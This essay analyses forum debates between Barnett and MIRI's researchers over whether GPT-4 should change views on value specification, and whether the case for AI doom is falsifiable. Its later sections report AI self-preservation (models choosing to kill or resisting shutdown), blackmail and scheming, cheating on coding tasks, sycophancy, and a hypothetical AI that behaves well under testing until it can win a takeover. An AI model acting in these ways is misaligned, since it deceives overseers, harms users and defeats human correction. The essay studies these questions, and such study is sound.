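The best known of the old texts is Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far away from it. A genie can grant this by flinging her out, because the wisher did not say that she should also be alive and unburned. Yudkowsky argued that a complete wish would have to include every judgement the wisher would make, and that describing them all would take a finite but not small amount of information. Barnett noted that an ordinary brain already contains these judgements, so a complete wish does not seem to require superhuman moral insight.

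Soares wrote in a 2016 paper on value learning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the following year, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out many things Mickey cares about. He also said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in correctly connecting the machine to the result. Barnett interpreted this as cleanly separating the problem of specifying an objective from the problem of getting a machine to pursue it, and as showing that MIRI worried about both.

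Barnett found his definition of value identification on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment. Its entry describes the problem as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from non-valuable outcomes", and names the complexity of human values as a central difficulty. Another Arbital page, which Barnett assumed was by Yudkowsky, describes an ideal function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return the universe's true value. The author thought such a function "probably solves the whole problem". He added that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for a rule that could learn this function.

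Barnett also challenged a slogan that MIRI's defenders liked to quote, "The genie knows but doesn't care", the title of an essay by Bensinger. He pointed out that the genie in the essay cares a great deal about the goal its programmers gave it, but not about what they meant, so the essay is about a genie that pursues a badly specified goal too faithfully. Bensinger largely agreed. He said he had written the essay before he worked at MIRI and that some of its points now looked false or confusingly put.

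### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky wrote that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what a person would approve of. He said that anyone who had used "clever textual close reading" to show that he had thought so had reached a contradiction and should start again. He also said that Barnett was missing a step in the argument about wishes. Programmers have no reliable way to put a chosen goal into an AI's preferences. An unreliable method might still work if the goal were as simple as a single bit of information, but human values contain far more information, so there is more to get wrong. Having that information in the AI's predictions helps only as much as good ball bearings help someone building a perpetual motion machine.

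Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was denying, and guessed that Yudkowsky was replying to the many people who had. A later commenter argued more sharply that quotations about what a superintelligence would understand do not bear on Barnett's argument, because GPT-4 is not a superintelligence. This seems right, but Yudkowsky's explanation of the missing step does bear on Barnett's argument. If complexity matters only for getting a goal into an AI's preferences, a separate function that people can consult does little to help.

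Soares admitted that he could "only barely maybe half-see" what Barnett was claiming. After several attempts, he wrote a version of the argument that Barnett accepted. It said that people had expected getting good moral answers out of a machine to take a lot of work, and it took little, so human values must be easier to extract from human data than Soares used to think. Soares said this would affect only the task of picking something worth optimising for, which he considered less than 20% of the problem.

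Soares did not think that GPT-4 had made much progress even on that task. It's easy to know to call an ambulance if a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He thought the hard part was finding a concept that remains good when a superintelligence optimises for it as far as possible. He thought ordinary people couldn't do this directly either, so it didn't help much that GPT-4 was as good as they are. Careful people could perhaps do it indirectly, by pointing the machine at whatever humans would endorse after reflection. He added that if this works, value learning is not all that hard.

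Bensinger went through the quotations one by one. He said the sentence from the 2016 paper was about a programmer who looks inside an AI, finds the part that represents a human's preferences, and connects it to the AI's own goals. The next lines explain why this is difficult. The AI might at first represent the human as a simple set of preferences and later as a mass of cells or atoms, and the connection has to keep working after that change. GPT-4 answers questions in English without anyone having to find a representation of preferences inside it. Barnett's quotation left out this context, which makes the sentence weaker evidence for his reading.

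Bensinger, who had helped with MIRI's main write-ups of the cauldron example, said they had used it to illustrate a gap in theory. It is surprisingly hard to write down a formal goal that a maximiser could pursue to fill a cauldron without doing anything drastic. He said it had not occurred to them that anyone would later check whether a neural network could fill a bucket safely. The commenter he was answering remembered MIRI saying over and over that nobody knew how to direct a general-purpose AI to do simple everyday jobs without its wanting to take over the world, and never calling the jobs an allegory. If MIRI did say that, GPT-4 should greatly change the views of anyone who believed the claim, provided that GPT-4 counts as a general-purpose AI, which the commenter thought it roughly did.

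Bensinger also asked what anyone gains from putting moral questions to an AI when programmers could always have asked a person. Barnett thought the function was much more valuable in a computer. Another reader explained that a language model can judge far more cases than any human adviser, and far faster, so developers could use it to train another system.

### MIRI's surprise at early language ability

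Bensinger readily granted that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 "so early", before it could match people at science in general. He called this an update to some of their models of AI. But he thought it could make alignment look easier only if MIRI had once believed that poor language ability was a major reason alignment was hard. If anyone at MIRI had believed that, it should be easy to find them saying so at some point in twenty years.

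Barnett cited a 2010 comment in which someone wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky had replied that he would try to remember the line. Bensinger was willing to call this a falsified prediction but said it had nothing to do with why alignment is hard. Another commenter disagreed that it had been falsified, arguing that in context it meant AI would take no more than a few decades to get from understanding English to controlling the Earth, and that those decades are not over.

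Barnett used the comment to suggest that if MIRI's researchers expected AI to master language only just before it became superintelligent, they would have assumed that it would understand human values too late for this to be useful. This could explain why they told stories about genies that take wishes literally. It would also mean that Bensinger's update was more relevant than he acknowledged, because if AI can judge outcomes years before it becomes superintelligent, researchers can use that ability in the meantime.

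In an earlier typed conversation, the researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky how strongly GPT-3 favoured Christiano's view of AI progress over Yudkowsky's own. Yudkowsky called it "some evidence" for the view of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. He thought Amodei's view was close to Christiano's. Yudkowsky did not accept that developers could reach human-equivalent performance simply by making GPT much larger.

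In comments under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky said he had become much less hopeful of success because AI was coming through deep learning, and nobody can see how such systems work. He was slightly more hopeful because language models might end up at the centre of AI, and sentences people can read might then play a central part in its thinking. So events had changed his mind, and had left him more pessimistic overall. He had little hope of putting a language model's picture of human morality in charge of a superintelligence. He would prefer to give an AI goals such as corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, and he said that such ideas are missing from the training data because humans do not have these values. A reader objected that people discuss them all the time, so a language model will have read about them.

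### Why caring might be harder than knowing

Whether MIRI should have changed its views depends partly on whether getting an AI to care about human values is a separate problem from getting it to understand them. Bensinger argues that it is. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about astrophysics and economics too, so training it to be generally capable tends to correct its picture of human psychology. But an AI that cares nothing for human welfare may be just as good at astrophysics as one that cares, so such training doesn't tend to correct its preferences, and its developers have to train in the right ones deliberately.

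One commenter replied that training penalises whatever its designers choose to penalise. If half of an AI's training examples require it to treat people well, training will penalise bad preferences as much as bad beliefs.

Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose makers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi instead, but believes it will get to calculate more of them if it makes diamonds for now. It behaves just as its makers want, so training does not penalise it. The commenter objected that training reinforces particular behaviour, and that a system will learn to scheme this coherently only if developers put it in situations that reward such scheming.

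Bensinger's example shows that an AI can behave well in training without having good preferences, but not that GPT-4 was likely to have bad ones. An AI also has to be fairly capable before it can plan around its makers. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly shared MIRI's view, was willing to say that current language models do care about people's preferences and about their own guardrails. He thought the problem had always been getting powerful AIs to care robustly, including under far more pressure than GPT-4 ever faced.

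### Attempts to find the disagreement

Several readers tried to restate the two positions, one of them as an imagined exchange. In it, Yudkowsky says that human values are complex, so nobody will get an AI to care about them by chance. Barnett replies that a very short message now points to them, namely a line of code that calls GPT and asks it what is good. Barnett called this summary reasonably accurate. Someone on MIRI's side answered that a line of code could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picks up, and that nobody thinks this would solve part of the alignment problem. Another reader thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the telephone thinks slowly and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be built into the AI that is making it.

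Another reader thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people tell you when you ask them, while MIRI meant something closer to what people would want if they knew more and had thought much longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 can supply the first about as well as a random person can. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a related distinction between people's answers to questions about morality and their values. He took MIRI to believe that a powerful AI which optimised hard for the answers would kill everyone. He thought the same was true of people's answers about corrigibility.

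MIRI's defenders disagreed about the crux of the dispute. One said it was that GPT-4 is only "pretty good" at extracting preferences, and that things will go well only if an AI is much better. Someone replied that it was odd to demand such a high standard and then illustrate it with a genie that doesn't know how to rescue your mother. Bensinger then said this was not the crux. He would be satisfied with an AI that corrigibly did one limited job and shut itself down, without solving any new moral problems, but he thought even this goal contained too much information to put into an AI reliably.

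Kokotajlo asked Barnett for a design. Barnett proposed, roughly, to ask a future language model whether each outcome is good and use its answers as the reward for training a more capable AI. He assumed that somebody had found a way to make the trained AI pursue what the reward was meant to measure. With that assumption, he gave the general strategy a better than 50% chance of working to his satisfaction. Kokotajlo said that the assumption sounded like "basically the whole alignment problem". On MIRI's view, Kokotajlo is right, so GPT-4 makes the rest of the design easier without making success much more likely.

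### What the evidence is worth under each claim

These invented figures show how much depends on what MIRI had claimed. Suppose that in 2016 someone thought it 75% likely that specifying human values is hard, and gave behaviour like GPT-4's a probability of 20% if it is hard and 80% if it is easy. Seeing that behaviour gives a likelihood ratio of 4 against the claim, which lowers its odds from 3:1 to 3:4 and its probability from 75% to about 43%.

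Suppose MIRI claimed only that it is hard to make a powerful AI care about human values. If a system as weak as GPT-4 would probably behave well whether or not that claim is true, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and someone who was 75% confident in the claim before seeing GPT-4 should still be about 75% confident.

The people in these two cases can agree completely about GPT-4, and further tests of it or its successors won't show which claim MIRI made in 2016. When Barnett said that GPT-4 was nearly as good as ordinary people at picking out what is worth optimising for, Soares replied that he didn't think they disagreed about that.

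MIRI may also have made both claims, as Barnett thinks. Suppose that alignment is hard if either specification or caring is hard, that the two questions are independent, and that GPT-4 bears only on specification, with the figures above.

| Probability that caring is hard | Probability that alignment is hard, before GPT-4 | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 71% |
| 75% | 94% | 86% |
| 90% | 97.5% | 94% |
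| 99% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

Someone who is unsure whether an AI would care about human values should become much more optimistic, but someone as confident on that question as MIRI's researchers should move by a few percentage points at most, even if Barnett is right about everything MIRI wrote. Barnett asked only that they update "in the direction of" alignment being easier, and did not say how far. An update of half a percentage point would satisfy his conclusion but be too small for anyone outside MIRI to notice.

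Mowshowitz argued that GPT-4's success at moral common sense had to be at least slightly good news, because everyone would have taken hopeless performance as bad news. This is conservation of expected evidence, and it also applies to the claim about caring. But the good news can be very slight. Suppose Soares was 90% sure that caring is hard, and gave a model like GPT-4 a 97% chance of answering moral questions well if caring is hard and a 99% chance if it is not. A failure would have raised his 90% to about 96%, while a success lowers it only to about 89.8%.

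Soares's recollection of an earlier conversation fits these numbers. In late 2021 or early 2022, people at OpenAI, or perhaps Anthropic, suggested testing whether language models have trouble with ethical questions. He predicted that the models would find them no harder than other questions. If he remembers correctly, GPT-4 did not surprise him and gave him no reason to update in 2023. Martin Randall, who later reviewed Barnett's post, accepted this but noted that GPT-3 had come out in 2020. Barnett was asking about a change between roughly 2007 and 2023, and Soares could have completed it before that conversation.

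People could also dispute the ratio for caring. GPT-4 does what its users mean because OpenAI trained it to, so people have already steered one system's behaviour toward what they want. As in the forum exchange about interpretability, how much this counts against MIRI depends on how closely weak systems resemble strong ones, which readers can't settle from MIRI's old essays.

### How far the old texts settle it

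MIRI's earlier writings rebut the crude accusation that it said a superintelligence would fail to understand people. Nobody in the discussion found anyone at MIRI saying so. In a 2017 research agenda, which Barnett himself quoted, MIRI warned that a system clever enough to work out what its makers intended must also be built to pursue those intentions. Soares made the same point in the abstract of his 2016 paper.

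The texts also show that MIRI regarded specification as a real difficulty. Bensinger once wrote that MIRI never considered a function like Barnett's "an important part of the alignment problem". This is hard to reconcile with an Arbital page that discusses the central problem of value identification, or with a talk in which Soares names an incomplete objective as the first difficulty. Bensinger had also explained that in 2014 MIRI reluctantly adopted "value specification" as a name for whatever would remain to be solved once people could make an AI reliably maximise diamonds. He called this remainder a "smallish but nontrivial part of the problem". So MIRI did recognise this category of problem, and GPT-4 is at least some evidence about what falls under it.

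Barnett's case is weaker on how good the function had to be. The function on the Arbital page takes a physical description of the whole universe and returns true value "in all its glory", while GPT-4 takes a paragraph of English and returns a sensible opinion. Barnett recognised this problem and argued that Yudkowsky was either asking for more than survival requires, or meant something close to human judgement and considered it unsolved in 2017. But Yudkowsky may have meant a function that stays safe when a superintelligence maximises it, which is short of perfection but far more than GPT-4 offers. The essay about wishes fits Barnett's reading better, although Yudkowsky also wrote there that a genie must share the wisher's values to be safe, which takes more than being able to list them.

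The 2017 agenda also contains a passage that helps MIRI more than Barnett. It says that writing out human intentions by hand is implausible if not impossible, and compares this to writing a rule that recognises cats. It then says that a system could learn to recognise cats from examples, and that intelligent agents might learn values in the same way. GPT-4 learned from examples. The agenda left open how early this would happen and whether it would produce anything safe to use.

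Randall built his account of the change around that question. He wrote that in 2007 "we" knew a superintelligence could extract human values, but that by the time one existed it would be too late to help. By 2023, he wrote, a tool could do a decent job of it and had not caused human extinction. He said "we" because he thought this was a general update and not only MIRI's, and because he had noticed how defensive the replies to Barnett were. His account is probably the best reading of the old texts. It is also close to what Bensinger had conceded about language, so much of the remaining disagreement is about how useful an early judge of outcomes will be.

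We can't tell from the texts how much weight MIRI gave each difficulty, and the size of the update depends mainly on this, as the table above shows. Soares gave his figure of less than 20% in 2023. In an earlier post, he had said that most of the problem was pointing an AI at anything at all. He explained that he used to begin with the fragility of human values because most audiences needed to hear that first. This is plausible, since speakers often start with the point that is easiest to grasp rather than the one that worries them most. But he gave this explanation afterwards, and it would fit almost any talk.

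Wentworth estimated that the Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger of 2016 would have recognised his account of their views about as readily as they do today. Such testimony is some evidence, but hindsight bias also distorts people's memories of their own opinions. Randall went further and argued that someone who read the old essays in 2024 has a better idea of what is in them than someone who read them in 2008. He was especially unimpressed by a note Yudkowsky had since added to the essay about wishes, which he read as denying that the essay was a parable about AI. A recent reader does know the words better, but the author may still know better what he meant, and Barnett's argument depends on both what the essays say and what Yudkowsky meant by them.

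The thread shows how hard this kind of reading is. Barnett complained that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had misread a post in which he said outright what he was not claiming. He then admitted that he had added his clearest paragraph on the difference between understanding and specification after they replied, though he thought an earlier paragraph already made the same point. The three were careful readers of a text written that month, and Barnett was there to correct them. A year later he wrote that he stood by the content but had been careless with his language. He restated his main point without MIRI's vocabulary, saying that around 2015 many people expected an AI to follow its stated goal rigidly to an extreme, and that language models mostly do not behave that way.

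### What a dated claim would have changed

Suppose Soares had published this prediction in 2016: "I give a 20% chance that by the end of 2025, an AI that cannot yet do scientific research will judge everyday outcomes as well as an average adult. If that happens, my probability that alignment is hard will fall from 90% to 85%." Conservation of expected evidence would commit him to raising that probability to about 91% if no such AI appeared. In 2023 Barnett could have asked whether GPT-4 met the description and, if it did, whether Soares had lowered his probability to 85%.

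Soares might equally have written that he gave such an AI an 80% chance of arriving, and that its arrival would lower his confidence in the conclusion only to 89.5%. Nobody could then have accused him of ignoring GPT-4, though they could still have called his numbers unreasonable. In either case he would have needed to give the second figure as well as the first, because Barnett and MIRI disagreed mostly about how the event bears on the conclusion. Christiano gave a figure of this second kind before the olympiad bet.

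Soares remembers making a prediction in 2021 or 2022, but there is no text of it and no number attached, and he isn't sure which company he made it to. It also came too late to show what he thought in 2016.

Barnett sought a better test for the future by asking Soares to name a kind of moral reflection that people can do and that language models will still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on writing from before 1991, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it came up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. He did not expect the coming models to manage this. But he said this would test the ability he had in mind only tangentially, and that even a success would not generally mean the AI could solve the problem.

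Kovarik made it easier to judge later whether he had ignored evidence, because he said in advance what would count against his view. He said he would update if developers could make language models that users cannot trick into breaking their rules, without relying on extra filters on inputs or outputs. He gave no date or probability.

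## The charge that the case for AI doom cannot be falsified

In 2023 Barnett argued that GPT-4 should have changed MIRI's mind. Two years later he made the broader complaint that hardly anything could change it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accused Yudkowsky and Soares of defending a theory that makes no clear predictions and only explains events afterwards. The three run Mechanize, a startup trying to automate people's jobs with AI, and their essay opens by noting that critics think this work will destroy the world. If they are right, the problem is worse than a failure to update, because the theory makes no clear predictions that evidence could contradict.

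Their target was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. The book argues that a superintelligence trained with anything like present methods will have preferences very different from human ones, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced people who love ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. They think it will be just as hard to predict what an AI will do once it has more power than it had in training.

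Barnett and colleagues found almost no research on real AI models in the chapter that makes this argument. They found instead a dialogue of about 800 words between two fictional aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company and its AI, Mink. They said they wanted a theory with consequences for weaker systems, not proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists. They called a theory without such consequences "functionally unfalsifiable".

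The complaint is older than the book. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* made the same complaint about *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the same danger. A defender of Bostrom replied that falsifiability does not work that way, but agreed that *Superintelligence* would have been even more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

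### Popper's criterion and three complaints

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, proposed in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. His favourite example was Einstein's theory of gravity, which would have been in serious doubt if astronomers had found no bending of starlight near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse. He contrasted it with Alfred Adler's psychology. An Adlerian could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one, so neither man's behaviour could count against Adler's theory. Popper meant his test to distinguish science from other kinds of thinking, and he did not hold that a theory is false because it fails.

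If somebody builds a superintelligence with present methods and people are still flourishing a century later, the title of MIRI's book is false. People who call MIRI's theory unfalsifiable are therefore wrong if they mean that it is compatible with every possible observation.

Critics may instead mean that the decisive observation would come too late to be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less agree, and this does not make them wrong. An engineer who says that a bridge will fall under its first fully loaded train can't be refuted before the train arrives, but the engineer can point to tests on the steel. Anyone who is very confident about an event that has never happened needs that kind of support, and Yudkowsky and Soares draw much of theirs from evolution.

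Barnett and colleagues think evolution is a poor substitute for tests on AI. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they compare it to the way a brain learns. They argue that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. In a passage-by-passage rebuttal, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answered that the same reasoning fails for extramarital sex. One of their readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that developers reach all those connections only through a simple measure of error and a standard rule for making adjustments, both of which would easily fit in a genome. This dispute is about how much evolution can tell us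 about AI, and it suggests that the book's evidence may be weak, but not that there is none.

The remaining complaint is that the case is vague, as Adler's theory was. The book says that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict", and someone who expects surprises can count nearly any surprise as a success. But one could make the claim more exact by having a developer write down how its next model will behave in several hundred unfamiliar situations, and having outsiders count the mistakes. If the developer kept getting almost everything right, even in situations very unlike those in training, Yudkowsky and Soares ought to become less confident.

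### Six pieces of evidence for "alien drives"

The book does have an online appendix that discusses real models. Barnett and colleagues take from it six lines of evidence that AIs "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness":

1. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, blackmailed, schemed, wrote worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) and left itself messages.
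2. Several AI models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
4. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
6. Language models drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

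Yudkowsky and Soares say that these cases look just like what a theory of alien drives predicts, and quite unlike what we would expect if making AIs nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, noting that Hitler, for example, was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people, and conclude that the cases fit a theory of "human drives" better.

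The two sides are making different comparisons, and both could be right. Suppose someone in 2022 considered three theories equally likely and estimated the probability, under each theory, that such a list would exist by the end of 2025. The figures are invented.

| Theory | Probability before | Chance of such a list | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs have alien drives | 33% | 60% | 46% |
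| AIs have human-like drives | 33% | 60% | 46% |
| It is easy to make AIs nice | 33% | 10% | 8% |

The list counts heavily against the idea that niceness is easy, but it doesn't favor either of the other two theories over the other. If the chance under human-like drives were 80%, that theory would end up at 53% and alien drives at 40%, which is still a small lead.

To compare the theories better, we would need to know what each one ruled out beforehand. The theory of human drives also has trouble ruling things out. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so almost anything they do will resemble something that a person or a character in a novel has done. If such a resemblance is enough to make behaviour human, it is hard to see what a chatbot could do that would count against the theory.

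Grok's outburst, in which it called itself MechaHitler, is a good example. S.K. points out that nobody had tricked Grok into it. The instructions that apparently caused it told Grok to treat opinions in the media as biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Almost nobody given those instructions at work would react as Grok did. A useful theory of human drives would have to predict how a person would react to such instructions, and we learn little about that from the fact that one human was Hitler.

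S.K. also offers an example of behaviour that is harder to call human. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. sees something similar in the "spiritual bliss" of two Claude models, and says people struggle to explain it. This is probably the sort of example Yudkowsky and Soares need. But mystics have drawn spirals for thousands of years, so a determined defender of human drives could call this behaviour human too. Barnett and colleagues cite no forecast in which either side specified beforehand which behaviour would count as alien.

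It may be possible to explain cheating and flattery without either theory. A reader on the forum argued that MIRI deserves no special credit for foreseeing them, because researchers had seen programs exploit badly chosen rewards before MIRI existed. The reader quotes a 1998 paper in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The example does take some credit from MIRI, but it also weakens the essay's argument. The bicycle program was not trained on human writing, so this sort of cheating need not come from imitating people.

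The cases of self-preservation come closer to having been predicted in advance. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would tend to resist being switched off, since it could not achieve the goal otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page of sources for a video that retells the book's fictional scenario, lists later research in which some leading models resisted shutdown when they had tasks to finish. But someone who expected language models to behave like people would have expected this too, because people don't want to die and have written many stories about machines that don't either.

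S.K. says that even if an AI's drives are human-like, alignment might be no easier than keeping Germans from embracing Nazism was. A forum reader called the question of alien preferences a red herring, since one superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous enough. Barnett and colleagues had anticipated something like this. They note that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent, and so should be willing to accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to people. That is a fair point against Yudkowsky and Soares, but it wouldn't worry a reader who fears superintelligent people as well as superintelligent AIs.

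Another commenter was fairly sure that Yudkowsky and Soares would be just as worried if none of the six cases had happened. If that is true, then by conservation of expected evidence the cases cannot have raised their confidence. The two can still fairly cite the cases to answer people who think niceness is easy, but not as a reason for their own certainty.

### Friendly chatbots and the office cookies

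Ordinary use gives Barnett and colleagues much more evidence. Millions of people talk to AIs every day, often in situations unlike anything in training, and Barnett and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that people rarely if ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone. Spencer Greenberg raised a similar point when he interviewed Soares on his podcast, Clearer Thinking, shortly before the book came out. He asked why chatbots that mostly try to help shouldn't give us hope, and Soares began his answer with human evolution.

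The book's fuller answer is that friendly talk is weak evidence, because developers trained the models until they talked that way. Many different goals could lead an AI to act friendly, and Yudkowsky and Soares think most of them would lead to disaster if a very capable AI pursued them hard.

Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everybody, but nobody should believe in such a plan without specific evidence. This is a good answer to anyone who merely counts possible goals, because a possible goal can still be very unlikely. But the comparison makes their case look stronger than it is. We trust the coworker largely because people have been sharing food for a very long time and almost none of it was poisoned, and nobody has any such experience with AIs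 that could kill everyone if they chose to.

The essay also says that the book's theory "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone. If so, the theory made a prediction about present systems that has failed, which means the theory is falsifiable and there is evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues can argue that the theory predicts nothing or that its prediction failed, but they can't make both arguments against the same version of it.

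S.K. denies that the theory predicted any such thing, arguing that no present AI could take over the world or survive without people, so even an AI with terrible goals would gain nothing by trying. On that view, the absence of plots has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A commenter in another thread imagined an AI that never considers rebelling unless it is certain that nobody is testing it and that it will win. That AI would pass every test. If someone claims that all AIs will be like this until the day of the takeover, their theory really is compatible with everything that could happen before then.

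Yudkowsky and Soares don't go that far, since they count misbehaviour as evidence. They can also reasonably give it more weight than friendly behaviour, within limits. Suppose that a model with alien drives would behave well in 90% of tests and a model with good ones in 99%. A bad result then multiplies the odds of alien drives by 10, while a good result divides them by only 1.1. But if the tests are independent, about 24 good results cancel a bad one. Someone who treats each case of misbehaviour as strong evidence therefore has to give friendly behaviour some weight. How much is hard to judge, because a million conversations with one model are nothing like a million independent tests.

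### Does falsifiability belong to one theory or to a pair?

Barnett had already made the charge in 2024, in comments on a MIRI post explaining its communications strategy. He wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% if nobody pauses AI development, while he put it below 20%. He argued that a theory that supports such high confidence in doom should also yield new predictions about the years before it.

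Yudkowsky's usual answer is that it can be easier to predict where things will end up than how they will get there. Barnett called this a cop-out, so other commenters supplied examples. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Anybody can predict that Stockfish, a chess program, will beat a human opponent, even without being able to predict its moves.

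Endpoints can be easier to predict than the paths to them. But physicists are sure the atom will decay because they have watched countless others decay and measured how many are left after one minute and after two. Similarly, we expect Stockfish to win because it has beaten people before. As one commenter put it, people who forecast the climate of 2100 almost always have a forecast for 2040 as well, and we would be suspicious if they didn't. Barnett also asked what game people are supposed to be playing against an AI, who is on each side, and why the loser should die, and the chess example doesn't answer these questions.

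Kokotajlo objected instead that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. "X is unfalsifiable", he said, makes sense only as shorthand for "X and Y make the same predictions", and in that case Y is just as unfalsifiable as X. He thought Barnett should have said that theories of doom and theories of safety unfortunately predict the same things until it is basically too late. In his view, this is no reason to prefer the theories of safety.

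Kokotajlo is describing a likelihood ratio of 1. If the two theories predict the same events up to some date, someone who starts out 80% confident in one of them and someone who starts out 20% confident in it should still be at 80% and 20% on that date. Until then, either would be wrong to accuse the other of ignoring the evidence.

Martin Randall, who later reviewed Barnett's post on GPT-4, thought that Kokotajlo had changed the meaning of "falsifiable". In the usual sense, one theory can be falsifiable while its rival isn't. Randall gave the example of the Second Coming. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would falsify the theory that he will never return, but no number of days without a return would falsify the theory that he will return some day. Kokotajlo answered that anyone who expects a return must give tomorrow some small probability, so each day without one is slight evidence against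 the theory, and enough such days would refute it or come close.

Randall also compared a theory that the sky must be green with a theory that it may or may not be green. The second theory cannot fail. If it gives green a 50% chance and the bolder theory gives it nearly 100%, a green sky earns the bolder theory about one bit of epistemic credit. The bolder theorist took a large risk for that bit, since any other colour would have all but refuted the theory. A vague theory may well be true, but its supporters can't gain much confidence in it from its successes.

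So Kokotajlo and Randall are answering different questions. Kokotajlo compares the predictions of two theories, which is necessary to find out whether new evidence can settle a dispute between them. Randall asks whether a theorist risked being wrong, and we need to know that to decide how much credit the theorist has earned.

Randall applied his question to MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, choosing the first to avoid cherry-picking. He took from it the predictions that an AI can get money, be charismatic and do interesting things over the internet without a robot body. These were not widely accepted at the time, and he thought they had held up very well. But they had no dates, so if the AIs of 2025 had lacked charisma, MIRI could have kept waiting.

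Kokotajlo thought that MIRI deserved more credit than Barnett gave it. In his account, MIRI said that human-level AI was coming and would kill everyone, while nearly everyone else said that it wasn't coming. As evidence accumulated, everyone else conceded that it was coming, but then called the claim that it would kill everyone unfalsifiable. This is a fair criticism of people who used to say that AI was very far off, but less so of Barnett, who already accepts that powerful AI is coming and disputes only that it will kill everyone.

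Kokotajlo also thought that falsifiability is useful for judging people, because fortune-tellers and pundits avoid predicting anything their listeners don't already expect. He rated MIRI above the average intellectual in this respect, but below some others who worry about AI. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had published detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo described his own views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, so a person can evidently hold something like MIRI's theory and still make predictions.

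Another commenter argued against MIRI's defenders that its researchers seem to have become more confident of doom over the years. If observations caused this, then by conservation of expected evidence other observations would have made them less confident, so their theory was falsifiable all along. Someone replied that people can also change their minds by thinking, as mathematicians do when they prove a theorem. Another participant, who had become more pessimistic, gave reasons mostly about people, such as how often others defended their hopes with bad arguments. Yudkowsky had blamed the opacity of deep learning. These are real observations, but they bear on whether people will manage to control AI and provide very little evidence about what AIs will want.

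### The single critical attempt

The book gives a reason to expect no decisive test. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone and a time after. Engineers can test their ideas only in the earlier period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the later one.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp boundary. They expect AIs to spend a long time in a middle range, like Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but could not conquer the world. During that time, they argue, people would see AIs resist control in some circumstances and could correct what went wrong. One commenter on the forum replied that the genus *Homo* lived among other animals for a long time before *Homo sapiens* rather suddenly overran the planet, so a long middle period might give little warning of how it ends. Another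 said that even slow progress must eventually produce a first AI that could disempower everyone, and that what this AI does then is the attempt that counts.

This part of the essay does not fit well with its title. If AIs spend years being hard to control but not yet able to win, the doom theory will face a test in those years. An AI with alien drives would have something to gain from resisting, so S.K.'s excuse for present models would no longer apply, and good behaviour would count heavily against Yudkowsky and Soares. The charge that nobody can test their theory until it's too late is most convincing if the boundary is sharp, as they say it is. But if it is sharp, nobody can test the method of trial and correction where it matters, either. Barnett and colleagues can point out that this method made cars and planes safe, and their opponents will answer that cars never became able to resist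 being recalled.

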